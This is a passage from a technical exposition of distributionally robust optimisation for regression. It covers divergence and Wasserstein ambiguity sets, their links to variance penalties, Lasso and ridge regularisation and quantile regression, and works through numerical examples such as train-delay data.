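At $\rho=6$ the formula gives a value above the largest loss, which no reweighting can reach. In ordinary regressions the formula usually holds for much larger $\rho$. If the residuals are normal and the loss is squared, the variance of the losses is twice the square of their mean and the smallest loss is close to zero, so the formula holds up to about $\rho=n$. For losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and Namkoong proved that it never overstates the worst case by more than $2M\rho/n$. They also proved that it is exact with high probability once the sample is large enough relative to $M^2$ divided by the true variance, a condition that may not be met when a model's losses hardly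 vary.

A ball of reweighted data points never contains a continuous source distribution, so the usual guarantee for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, does not apply. Duchi and Namkoong instead show that, for bounded losses and model classes that are not too rich, each model's true risk is, with high probability, at most its training loss plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n}$ and a term of order $1/n$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) leaves out the variance term, which can differ a lot between models. The worst-case loss over the chi-square ball includes it, and ρ sets the level of confidence. Duchi and Namkoong also give an example of faster learning and report tests on classification, both of which bear on generalisation without distribution shift.

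### Why not penalise the variance directly?

An analyst could minimise the sum of the mean and standard deviation of the losses without introducing an opponent, but this sum need not be convex in the coefficients, even if the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the absolute loss of a single prediction θ when the response is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.75 at θ = 0 but has two minima of 0.71, at θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25. The standard deviation also levels off for very large θ, where the losses are all large and similar in size.

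The worst-case risk avoids this because it is a maximum of weighted sums $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$. No weight is negative, so each sum is convex whenever the losses are. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case risk is then convex for every radius.

The two objectives differ when a weight $q_i$ in the formula above is negative. This weight is the rate at which the mean plus penalty changes as the loss $\ell_i$ rises, so when it is negative, making a good prediction slightly worse lowers the mean plus penalty. With $\rho=5$, raising the smallest of the four losses from 1 to 2 lowers the mean plus penalty from 9.59 to 9.54. The worst-case risk stays at 9.53, because the opponent's weight on that point is already zero.

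*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the same comparison in terms of risk measures and states that a direct variance penalty is in general neither convex nor coherent. The penalty is convex when the loss is linear in the decision, as in choosing a portfolio of investments. This exception does not apply to regression, because squared and absolute loss are not linear in the coefficients.

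### The KL ball and exponential weights

The KL ball leads to weights that grow exponentially with the loss. For any allowed weights and any number $t>0$,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\frac1t\sum_i q_i\log\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{nq_i}+\frac1t\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i).$$

The last sum is the KL divergence, which is at most ε. The logarithm is concave, so the average of logarithms in the first term is at most the logarithm of the average. This gives an upper bound for each $t$, and the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk:

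$$\max_{q}\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\inf_{t>0}\left\{\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\Big)+\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\right\}.$$

If the minimum occurs at a finite $t$, the worst weights are proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), a paper on training language models, credits this result to Hu and Hong. Finding the weights requires a search only over $t$, regardless of the number of data points. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) applies the same weights to draws from a Bayesian posterior and notes that the only model-specific requirement is being able to compute the losses.

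For the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a radius of 0.125, which matches $\rho=0.5$ above, the search gives $t=0.128$. The weights are about 0.15, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.48, and the worst-case risk is 5.88, compared with 5.77 for the chi-square ball. Exponential weights favour the large loss more than linear weights do. They also stay positive until the radius reaches log 4, or 1.39, where the largest loss has all the weight.

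The difference between the two balls disappears as the radius shrinks. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for any $\varphi$ that is smooth and strictly convex, the worst-case risk is approximately

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}}{\varphi''(1)}} .$$

The chi-square and KL divergences both have $\varphi''(1) = 1$, so the choice between them hardly matters when the ball is small.

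The first term in the KL formula also has a life of its own as a training objective. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the exponentially tilted loss

$$R_t=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\Big)$$

with a fixed $t$ chosen by the user. It approaches the mean loss as $t$ goes to zero and the largest loss as $t$ goes to infinity. In the example above it is 4.90, and the term $\varepsilon/t$ adds the remaining 0.98. If every loss is smooth and strongly convex, so is the tilted loss for positive $t$. Its curvature can grow in proportion to $t$, however, which makes strong tilts harder to optimise. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, their solvers took up to two or three times as long as ERM.

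Negative values of $t$ do the opposite of DRO by reducing the weight of large losses. In a linear regression, this stops outliers from pulling the line towards them, as they would with a positive $t$. The formula treats a large loss the same way whether it comes from a neglected group or a typing error.

For small $t$, the tilted loss is about $\bar\ell+\tfrac t2\mathrm{Var}$, so a fixed tilt penalises the variance of the loss, while a fixed ball penalises its square root. This affects how the settings carry over between datasets. If an analyst measures train delays in seconds instead of minutes, every squared loss becomes 3,600 times as large. The ball still gives the same fit in the new units, but the tilted loss does so only if $t$ is made 3,600 times smaller. In the terms of the previous section, the worst-case risk over a KL ball is a coherent risk measure, but the tilted loss breaks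 the rule on multiplying losses by a positive number.

### Other limits on the weights penalise other kinds of spread

Gotoh and colleagues define a set's worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case risk rises when the set starts to grow. This rate measures the spread of the losses, and each type of set corresponds to a different measure of spread.

| Limit on the weights | Measure of spread | Value for 1, 2, 3, 10 |
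|---|---|---|
| Chi-square or KL ball | Standard deviation, times √2 | 5 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Half the range | 4.5 |
| A cap slightly above 1/n on each weight | Mean minus the smallest loss | 3 |
| Mostly the original weights, with a small share free | Largest loss minus the mean | 6 |

The numbers are not comparable between rows because the sizes of the sets are defined in different ways. The measures can also rank two models differently. The third row is CVaR with α just below 1, which depends only on the losses below the mean. Suppose one model has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and another has losses of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 11.5. Both have a mean of 4. At α = 10/11, the CVaR is 4.30 for the first model and 4.25 for the second, so the second model has the lower CVaR despite its larger maximum loss and standard deviation. A mild CVaR therefore gives poor protection against a few very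 large losses. Gotoh and colleagues conclude more generally that a fit can be robust by one measure and less robust than ERM by another.

### The first step away from ERM is cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found that a little robustness reduces the spread of the loss much more than it raises the average. They let the opponent choose any weights, with a penalty of $D_\varphi(q)/\delta$ for departing from the original ones, instead of using a ball with a fixed radius. A larger δ reduces this penalty, so δ acts like a radius. With the chi-square divergence, the worst case is exactly $\bar\ell+\tfrac\delta2\mathrm{Var}$ as long as no weight reaches zero.

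The fitted coefficients move away from the ERM solution by an amount proportional to δ. The ERM solution minimises the mean loss, so the slope of the mean loss is zero there and the move raises it only in proportion to δ². The variance of the losses generally has a nonzero slope there, so the same move reduces it in proportion to δ. *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018) describes the reduction in variance as "an order of magnitude larger" than the increase in the mean loss, where "order of magnitude" refers to the power of δ, not a factor of ten.

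Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) show in *Worst-case sensitivity* that the δ that matches a small ball of radius ε is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. As the radius grows, the variance therefore falls in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the mean rises in proportion to ε.

For the late train, with delays of 0, 0 and 6 minutes, predicting $b$ gives a mean squared loss of $8+(b-2)^2$, and the variance of the three losses is $32(3-b)^2$. With a chi-square ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the robust prediction is $b=2+4\sqrt\varepsilon$ until it reaches 3.

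| Radius ε | Prediction | Mean loss | Variance of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.0006 | 2.1 | 8.01 | 25.9 |
| 0.0025 | 2.2 | 8.04 | 20.5 |
| 0.0156 | 2.5 | 8.25 | 8 |
| 0.0625 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The step from 2 to 2.1 lowers the variance by 19 per cent and raises the mean by about 0.1 per cent. Later steps raise the mean more for each unit of variance they remove. Going from 2.5 to 3 removes the remaining variance of 8 but adds 0.75 to the mean.

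The result requires the loss to be strictly convex and twice differentiable in the coefficients, with finite moments, and $\varphi$ to be smooth around 1 with $\varphi''(1)>0$. Absolute loss is neither strictly convex nor twice differentiable. In the train example, the mean absolute loss therefore has a kink instead of a flat bottom at the ERM prediction of 0. With a chi-square ball, the prediction stays at 0 for every radius below 0.0625 and then jumps to 3, which raises the mean absolute loss from 2 to 3.

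The variance must also have a nonzero gradient at the ERM solution, and in regression the gradient may be zero. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) gives a general formula for the direction in which the solution first moves. For linear regression with squared loss and a chi-square or KL penalty, the formula amounts to fitting a second least-squares regression that predicts the cubes of the ERM residuals from the same features, then adding δ times its coefficients to those of ERM. For the train, the residuals are −2, −2 and 4 and the mean of their cubes is 16, so the prediction moves by about 16δ when δ is small. If the true relationship is linear and the noise is symmetric around it, the cubes average to zero at all feature values, and with unlimited data the robust fit is the same as the ordinary one. Divergence balls therefore change a least-squares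 regression substantially only when the residuals are skewed or the linear model misses part of the pattern.

### Choosing the radius with the mean–variance frontier

Increasing δ at first reduces the variance of the loss with little increase in its mean, but the trade-off then worsens. To choose δ, Gotoh and colleagues therefore fit the model for a range of values and plot the mean loss against the variance, which gives the mean–variance frontier. Because every fit looks better on the training sample than it would on new data, they estimate both quantities for new data with the bootstrap, which refits the model on many datasets drawn with replacement from the original one. The analyst then picks a point on the frontier before further reductions in variance raise the mean loss too much. In the train example, that might be a prediction between 2.2 and 2.5.

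The frontier is an alternative to two common rules for choosing the radius. One sets the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a given probability, such as 95 per cent. Gotoh and colleagues object that this probability is unrelated to the data or the loss, and report examples in which the rule leads to a high mean loss on new data. The other rule picks the radius with the lowest estimated mean loss on new data, usually by cross-validation. It can select a radius of zero even when the model is very uncertain, because it doesn't take into account reductions in the spread of the loss.

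The value of reducing the variance of the loss depends on how the model will be used. A small spread limits how much the mean loss can rise when the weights of the data points change slightly, so it is useful when the target distribution may differ a little from the source. Someone who is certain that the two are the same, and who cares only about average accuracy, has no reason to accept a higher mean loss in exchange for lower variance and should prefer cross-validation. The robust fit may still be more accurate on new data, but Gotoh and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this. The analyst must also decide how large a reduction in variance justifies a given rise in the mean, because the mean-variance frontier does not settle this.

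The variance in all these results is the spread of one model's losses across data points, not the variation of the fitted model across samples. Penalising the spread can make the fitted model vary more. *Worst-case sensitivity* notes that robust solutions can vary either less or more than those of ERM. A simple case where they vary more is a model with only an intercept and normally distributed responses. For small δ, the robust prediction under squared loss is approximately the sample mean plus δ times the average cubed residual. The true value of that average is zero, and its sampling noise is independent of the sample mean, so the penalty adds noise to the prediction without correcting any error.

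## Wasserstein balls and regularised regression

For four observations of one feature and a response, (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), the least-squares line through the origin has slope 1 and misses every point by 1. A divergence ball reweights the points, which cannot raise the average loss when all four losses are equal, so the slope stays at 1 for any radius. A Wasserstein ball moves the points and can reduce the slope to 0.25. For linear models, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is often the training loss combined with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so analysts have long produced similar fits by adding such a penalty directly.

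### The cost of moving a distribution

Moving probability mass from place to place turns one distribution into another. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare this to reshaping a pile of dirt. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much mass goes from each point $z$ to each point $z'$. If moving a unit of mass costs the $p$th power of the distance, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the $p$th root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

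$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At infinite order, it is the longest distance that any mass has to travel under the best plan.

The late train example shows how the order affects the distance. The train's delays were 0, 0 and 6 minutes. If each delay grows by one minute, the new distribution is at distance 1 from the old one at every order. If only the longest delay grows, from 6 to 9 minutes, the distance is 1 at order 1, 1.73 at order 2 and 3 at infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to moving a few points a long way, so a ball of a given radius contains fewer distributions as the order rises.

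The analyst also chooses the norm that measures distance and decides which parts of an observation can move. In the classical results, only the features can move, because the distance between observations with different responses is defined as infinite.

### The dual form of the worst-case risk

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a search over one number is enough to find the worst-case risk. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, start from the identity

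$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda\|z'-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution and $\delta$ the radius. (Their own $\delta$ is the radius already raised to the power $p$, so their penalties contain its square root.)

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the opponent can move each observation separately to wherever the loss minus the penalty for the move is largest. The term $\lambda\delta^p$ is the penalty for the whole transport allowance.

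Under any distribution in the ball, the average loss equals the average of the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost, plus $\lambda$ times the average transport cost. The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most $\lambda\delta^p$, so the right-hand side is an upper bound for every $\lambda$. A duality theorem shows that minimising over $\lambda$ gives equality, under mild conditions on the loss and the transport cost.

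### Squared loss: a movement budget for each observation

As noted earlier, moving an observation's features by a distance $t$ adds at most $t\|\beta\|_*$ to the size of its residual. In September 2026, Stefansson and colleagues used this fact and the dual form to prove that, for squared loss and every order from 2 to infinity, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta .$$

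The opponent can move each observation by at most its own distance $t_i$, and the order of the Wasserstein distance determines how unequal these limits can be. The opponent gains nothing by splitting an observation's probability mass between several places.

At infinite order, no budget can exceed $\delta$, so the opponent sets them all to $\delta$. The worst-case risk is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 ,$$

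which is the objective of adversarial training. In adversarial training, the analyst fits a model to inputs that an attacker has changed by up to $\delta$ each, in the most harmful direction.

At order 2, the budgets have a root mean square of at most $\delta$. A root mean square is a norm up to a constant factor, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The root mean square of $|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*$ is therefore at most the root mean square of the residuals plus $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. The two are equal if the budgets are proportional to the residuals, which the opponent is free to arrange. Hence the worst-case risk is

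$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\delta\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

Squaring does not change which coefficients are best, so the robust fit minimises the root mean squared error plus $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. With the maximum norm, the fit is the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso whose penalty weight does not depend on the noise level. With the Euclidean norm, it is a version of ridge regression with an unsquared penalty.

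When the squares are multiplied out, the objectives at order 2 and infinite order differ in only one term. Both contain the mean squared error and $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. The remaining term is $2\delta\|\beta\|_*$ times the root mean squared residual at order 2, or times the mean absolute residual at infinite order. The mean absolute residual is never the larger of the two, and they are equal when all residuals have the same magnitude. For example, if a model has residuals of −2, −2 and 4, its mean squared error is 8. With a dual norm of 1 and a radius of 1, the objective is about 14.66 at order 2 and 14.33 at infinite order.

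| Order | Movement budgets | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71, 0.71, 1.41 | 14.66 |
| 4 | 0.92, 0.92, 1.11 | 14.42 |
| Infinite | 1, 1, 1 | 14.33 |

Order 2 lets the opponent concentrate on the observation that the model already predicts badly, but the worst-case risk hardly changes.

### Order 1: losses with a limited slope

Some losses never rise by more than a fixed amount $L$ per unit of residual. Absolute loss has this property with $L=1$. So does the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Moving the features of an observation by $t$ then raises its loss by at most $Lt\|\beta\|_*$. At order 1 the average distance moved is at most $\delta$, so the worst-case risk is at most

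$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(r_i)+\delta L\|\beta\|_* .$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that this bound is exact for convex losses if the features can take any real value. With absolute loss, this is because moving any point away from the fitted line adds $\|\beta\|_*$ to its loss per unit of distance. The Huber loss reaches its steepest slope only at large residuals. If all the residuals are small, the opponent can still approach the bound by moving a tiny share $\gamma$ of one observation a distance $\delta n/\gamma$. The gain approaches the bound as $\gamma$ shrinks, and there may be no worst-case distribution.

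One formula covers orders 1 and 2. Suppose the loss is the $r$th power of some function of the data, and that this function rises by at most $L(\beta)$ per unit of distance. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give conditions under which the worst-case risk at order $r$ is

$$\Big[(\text{average loss})^{1/r}+\delta L(\beta)\Big]^r .$$

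Setting $r=1$ gives the penalised average above, and setting $r=2$ with the absolute residual as the function gives the square-root form. Without the extra conditions, the formula is still an upper bound.

### A regression with one feature

For the four observations at the start of this section, a model with slope $\beta$ has a mean squared error of $(\beta-1)^2+1$. At order 2, its worst-case risk is

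$$\Big(\sqrt{(\beta-1)^2+1}+\delta|\beta|\Big)^2 .$$

Let the radius be 0.6. At the least-squares slope of 1, the worst-case risk is $(1+0.6)^2=2.56$. The opponent moves the point (1, 2) to (0.4, 2) and the point (1, 0) to (1.6, 0), and mirrors these moves on the left, so every residual grows in size from 1 to 1.6. At a slope of 0.25, the root mean squared error is 1.25 and the penalty is 0.15, so the worst-case risk is $1.4^2=1.96$. No other slope does better, because the derivative of their sum is $-0.75/1.25+0.6=0$ there.

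For a general radius, the same calculation gives a slope of $1-\delta/\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ until this reaches zero.

| Radius δ | Robust slope | Mean squared error | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5625 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
| 0.707 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.91 |

Small radii again add little to the ordinary error. A radius of 0.1 shrinks the slope by a tenth and raises the ordinary error by 1 per cent. At a radius of 0.6, the ordinary error is 56 per cent higher than under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and the worst-case risk is 23 per cent lower. Adversarial training with the same radius gives a slightly steeper slope, 0.29, and an ordinary error of 1.50.

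From a radius of $1/\sqrt2$ on, the robust model ignores the feature. Stefansson and colleagues derived this threshold for any dataset and any order from 2 upwards. If the rows of $X$ are the feature vectors, setting all coefficients to zero is optimal exactly when

$$\delta\ge\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n^{1/p}\|y\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Here $\|y\|_q$ is the $q$th root of the sum of $|y_i|^q$, and the numerator uses the norm that measures movement. In the example, the threshold is 0.707 at order 2 and 1 at infinite order.

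If there are more features than observations, many coefficient vectors usually fit the sample exactly. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the robust model still fits every observation exactly when the radius is positive but below a certain threshold. At order 2, this is because the root mean squared error has a kink at zero. Even the smallest departure from a perfect fit raises the error in proportion to its size, and any reduction in a weak penalty is too small to offset the increase. The ball then only determines which exact fit is used, namely the one with the smallest dual norm. With a single observation in which the two thermometers and the later temperature all agree, a small Euclidean ball would give the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) rather than (1, 0) or (4, −3).

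### From uncertain data to uncertain distributions

The link between worst-case regression and penalties predates the use of Wasserstein balls. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, assumed that features and responses contain unknown errors of limited size and minimised the worst-case residual. They interpreted the method as Tikhonov regularisation, the general form of ridge regression, with a rigorous way to compute the penalty weight.

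Xu and colleagues later proved that separate limits $c_j$ on the errors in each feature column lead to the lasso-type penalty $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$. In their proof, the worst errors all point along the residual vector, so they add up instead of cancelling. They also obtained every other norm penalty from a matching set of errors, and a Euclidean limit on the whole error matrix recovers the formulation of El Ghaoui and Lebret. If every $c_j$ equals $\sqrt n\,\delta$, dividing the lasso-type objective by $\sqrt n$ gives the root mean squared error plus $\delta\sum_j|\beta_j|$. The order-2 Wasserstein ball with the maximum norm gives the same objective, although the derivation by Xu and colleagues uses no probabilities.

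Blanchet and colleagues, who derived the square-root Lasso from a Wasserstein ball, think that replacing a set of errors with a set of distributions helps in choosing the radius, though they concede that the change may look cosmetic. As a sample grows, it comes closer to the distribution it was drawn from. Statistical theory describes how fast this happens, so the radius can be chosen to suit the sample size. A fixed set of errors has no such natural link to the sample size.

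### Where the penalty changes or disappears

The equivalences depend on the loss, the values the data can take, and the transport cost. Changing these can make the worst-case risk infinite, lower than the penalised objective, or equal to an objective with a different penalty.

**Squared loss with an order below 2.** Squared loss grows faster with distance than the transport cost does. In the one-feature example at order 1, with a radius of 0.6 and a slope of 1, the opponent can move 1 per cent of the mass by 60, which adds about 37 to the risk. Moving 0.01 per cent of the mass by 6,000 uses the same budget and adds about 3,600. The added risk has no limit, so every model with a non-zero slope has an infinite worst-case risk. Squared loss therefore needs an order of at least 2.

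**Bounded features.** The formulas assume that the opponent can move a point as far as the budget allows in any direction. If features have natural limits, as percentages do, the true worst case can be milder. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in their 2019 tutorial with a single observation at 0 and a loss that is zero up to 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. At order 1, the penalty formula gives a worst-case risk of $\delta$. If no value can exceed 2, the opponent's best move is to shift a share $\delta/2$ of the mass to 2, where the loss is 1, so the worst-case risk is only $\delta/2$. If the feature in the one-feature regression must stay between −1 and 1, then at infinite order and a radius of 0.6, two of the four points cannot move in the harmful direction, and the worst-case risk of the least-squares slope is 1.78 instead of 2.56. The penalised objective is still an upper bound, but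 it protects against data that cannot occur. For piecewise linear losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show how to solve the bounded problem exactly as a convex programme, though this programme is no longer a regression with a simple norm penalty.

**Discrete features.** A feature that is either 0 or 1 can change only by 1, so at infinite order with a radius of 0.6, the ambiguity set for a model with only this feature contains only the sample, and the true worst-case fit is ERM. Adversarial training would still shrink the coefficient, because it allows for values such as 0.6 that the feature cannot take. At order 2 the adversary can change the feature in up to 36 per cent of the observations, the square of the radius, and at order 1 in up to 60 per cent. The harm depends on the residuals of the affected observations, so a norm penalty is at best an approximation.

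Labels in classification raise the same problem, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solved exactly for order 1. If the distance between opposite labels is finite, each observation contributes either its own loss or its loss under the opposite label minus a penalty for the switch, whichever is larger. The problem reduces to the usual penalised classifiers only if that distance is infinite.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues criticise the assumption that only features move. Under this assumption, every distribution in the Wasserstein ball gives the responses exactly the same distribution as in the sample, as if no future delay could differ from those already recorded. They consider finite transport costs for the responses more plausible.

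With squared loss and order 2, letting the responses move replaces $\|\beta\|_*$ by the dual norm of the longer vector $(-\beta,1)$, as Blanchet and colleagues show for a family of norms that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. The effect on the fit depends strongly on the norm, as the table shows for the one-feature example with a radius of 0.6.

| What can move, and how distance is measured | Penalty | Robust slope | Worst-case risk |
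|---|---|---|---|
| Feature only | $0.6\lvert\beta\rvert$ | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| Both, maximum norm | $0.6(\lvert\beta\rvert+1)$ | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Both, Euclidean norm | $0.6\sqrt{\beta^2+1}$ | 0.65 | 3.15 |
| Both, sum norm | $0.6\max(\lvert\beta\rvert,1)$ | 1 | 2.56 |

Under the maximum norm, the opponent can move the response as well as the feature without using more of the budget. This adds a constant to the penalty, which raises the worst-case risk but does not change the slope. Under the sum norm, moving the response leaves less of the budget for the feature. For slopes below 1, moving the response increases the loss more than moving the feature, and a smaller slope does not protect against errors in the response, so the robust fit is ERM at every radius. Giving the opponent more options can therefore reduce shrinkage, and an analyst who adds response errors for realism should check how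 they change the penalty.

### Quantile regression

Absolute loss is simple because its slope has the same size on both sides of zero. Moving every point away from the fitted line by $\delta$ increases the loss as much as possible, and this shift stays within the Wasserstein ball at every order. Quantile regression at level $\tau$ instead weights errors by $\tau$ when predictions are too low and by $1-\tau$ when they are too high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* derives the robust version for all orders, allowing both features and responses to move. The robust slope coefficients are those of a penalised quantile regression, but the intercept differs from the penalised one at every order above 1, except for the median.

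At infinite order the result follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the response minus the prediction, and let $h=\delta\|(\beta,-1)\|_*$ be the most that the opponent can change it. The worst-case loss of the observation is

$$\max\{\tau(u+h),\;(1-\tau)(h-u)\}.$$

This equals the ordinary quantile loss at $u+(2\tau-1)h$, plus the constant $2\tau(1-\tau)h$. The constant is the penalty on the coefficients. The shift inside the loss raises the best intercept by $(2\tau-1)h$ compared with the penalised regression. For the 90 per cent quantile of a train's delay, with no features and a possible error of one minute in each delay, the prediction rises by 0.8 minutes.

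For the 90 per cent quantile, the penalty at order 2 is $0.3h$ and the intercept rises by $1.33h$. At order 1 the penalty is $0.9h$ and the intercept does not change. Raising it would give no protection, because the opponent can move a tiny share of the mass very far upwards, which adds 0.9 to the expected loss per unit of budget whatever the intercept is.

The correction can improve predictions because sample quantiles at levels close to 1 tend to be too low, and the correction raises them. Zhang, Mao and Wang conclude that for small radii the robust fit has a lower loss on new data than the penalised fit in this situation, and their simulations support this. If the penalised estimate is already too high, the correction can make it worse.

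They also proved that, for any order above 1, the quantile loss and its rescaled and shifted versions are the only convex losses for which the worst-case risk with an optimal intercept always equals the ordinary risk plus a fixed multiple of the radius. The result for squared loss is consistent with this because it adds the radius to the root mean squared error, not the mean squared error.

### Does the method only rename regularisation?

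The slope of 0.25 in the one-feature example can also be obtained without an opponent. The Lasso gives the same slope if the analyst adds $1.5|\beta|$ to the mean squared error, and so does ridge regression with a penalty of $3\beta^2$. More generally, setting the derivatives to zero shows that an order-2 fit with the maximum norm is also a Lasso fit with weight $2\delta$ times the fit's root mean squared error. With the Euclidean norm, it is a ridge fit with weight $\delta$ times the root mean squared error divided by the length of the coefficient vector, as long as neither the error nor the length is zero. Xu and colleagues note that adding the penalty to the error or to its square gives the same solutions after a change of the penalty weight.

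For squared loss at order 2 with fixed responses, the objection is largely right. An analyst who picks the radius by cross-validation is choosing from the same models as one who tunes the Lasso or ridge regression, and the robust derivation cannot make those models more accurate. If the Wasserstein fit beats unpenalised least squares, that is evidence for penalties in general, and only a comparison with a tuned Lasso or ridge regression could show a further benefit. The objection is weaker for adversarial training, whose objective also contains the mean absolute residual, and it fails for bounded features and for quantile regression, where the robust fit can differ from the penalised one.

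Even where the robust and regularised models are the same, the equivalence helps in choosing the norm for the penalty. Suppose one of the two thermometers is accurate to 0.1 degrees and the other to 1 degree. If the opponent may move each reading by up to its own margin of error, the penalty is $0.1|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|$. The coefficients (0.5, 0.5) then have a penalty of 0.55 and (1, 0) has a penalty of 0.1, so the fit relies on the accurate thermometer. The usual practice of rescaling every feature to variance 1 would treat the two alike, because their readings in the training data were identical. A feature's variance can have little to do with how wrong its readings might be.

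The equivalence also gives the penalty weight a meaning, because the radius is a distance in the units of the features. Someone who knows the instruments can therefore judge whether 0.6 is a reasonable error. For the order-2 fit with fixed responses, the radius doesn't depend on the unit of the response, whereas changing from minutes to seconds would require a Lasso weight 60 times larger. The minimum of the objective also gives an upper bound on the error. The model with slope 0.25 has a mean squared error of at most 1.96 on any distribution that differs from the sample only by feature movements with a root mean square of up to 0.6. Chu and colleagues consider the penalised form easier to compute and the robust form more useful for understanding the geometry of the data and the degree of protection.

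However, the guarantee does not imply that the robust model is a good choice for the changes inside the ball. In the worst case, every feature moves in the direction that makes its residual larger, while ordinary measurement errors have no such aim. Suppose the feature in the example picks up independent random errors with mean zero and variance $v$ when the model is in use. A model with slope $\beta$ then has a risk of

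$$(\beta-1)^2+1+v\beta^2 .$$

Errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 have $v=0.36$ and lie inside the ball, but the robust slope has a risk of about 1.59, compared with only 1.36 for the least-squares slope. The robust slope has the lower risk only when the standard deviation exceeds 0.77. The best slope for $v=0.36$ is 0.74, with a risk of 1.26. Minimax regret is based on comparisons with the best available model, which worst-case risk does not include. Ridge regression finds the best slope with a weight of 0.36, the variance of the errors, whereas the robust fit corresponds to a ridge weight of 3. If the expected errors are random, setting the radius to their standard deviation therefore penalises the coefficients far too heavily in this example.

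## How much the fitted model changes from sample to sample

Two analysts who draw separate samples from the same distribution will fit different coefficients, predict different values and perhaps select different features. Under squared loss, this variation adds directly to the risk. Let $f(x)$ be the true mean response for features $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the fitted prediction and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Averaged over training samples, the expected squared error on a new response is

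$$\sigma^2+\big(\mathbb{E}\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x).$$

The middle term is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction over many samples. A method that varies less therefore predicts better only if its squared bias rises by less than its variance falls. For example, a rule that predicts a 4-minute delay for every train, whatever the data, has zero variance but possibly a very large bias. Norm penalties lower variance and raise bias by shrinking the coefficients. Concentrating on the largest residuals does not shrink them, so it is less clear why it should make the fit vary less.

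### Stable regression

Bertsimas and Paskov (2020), in *Stable Regression*, argue that it does. They start from the common practice of splitting the data at random into a training set, which determines the coefficients, and a validation set, which determines the penalty weight. A different split gives a different model. They replace the random split with an opponent who picks the $k$ training points that the model fits worst:

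$$\min_{\beta}\;\max_{z}\;\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\lambda\sum_j\Gamma(\beta_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\in\{0,1\},\;\sum_i z_i=k .$$

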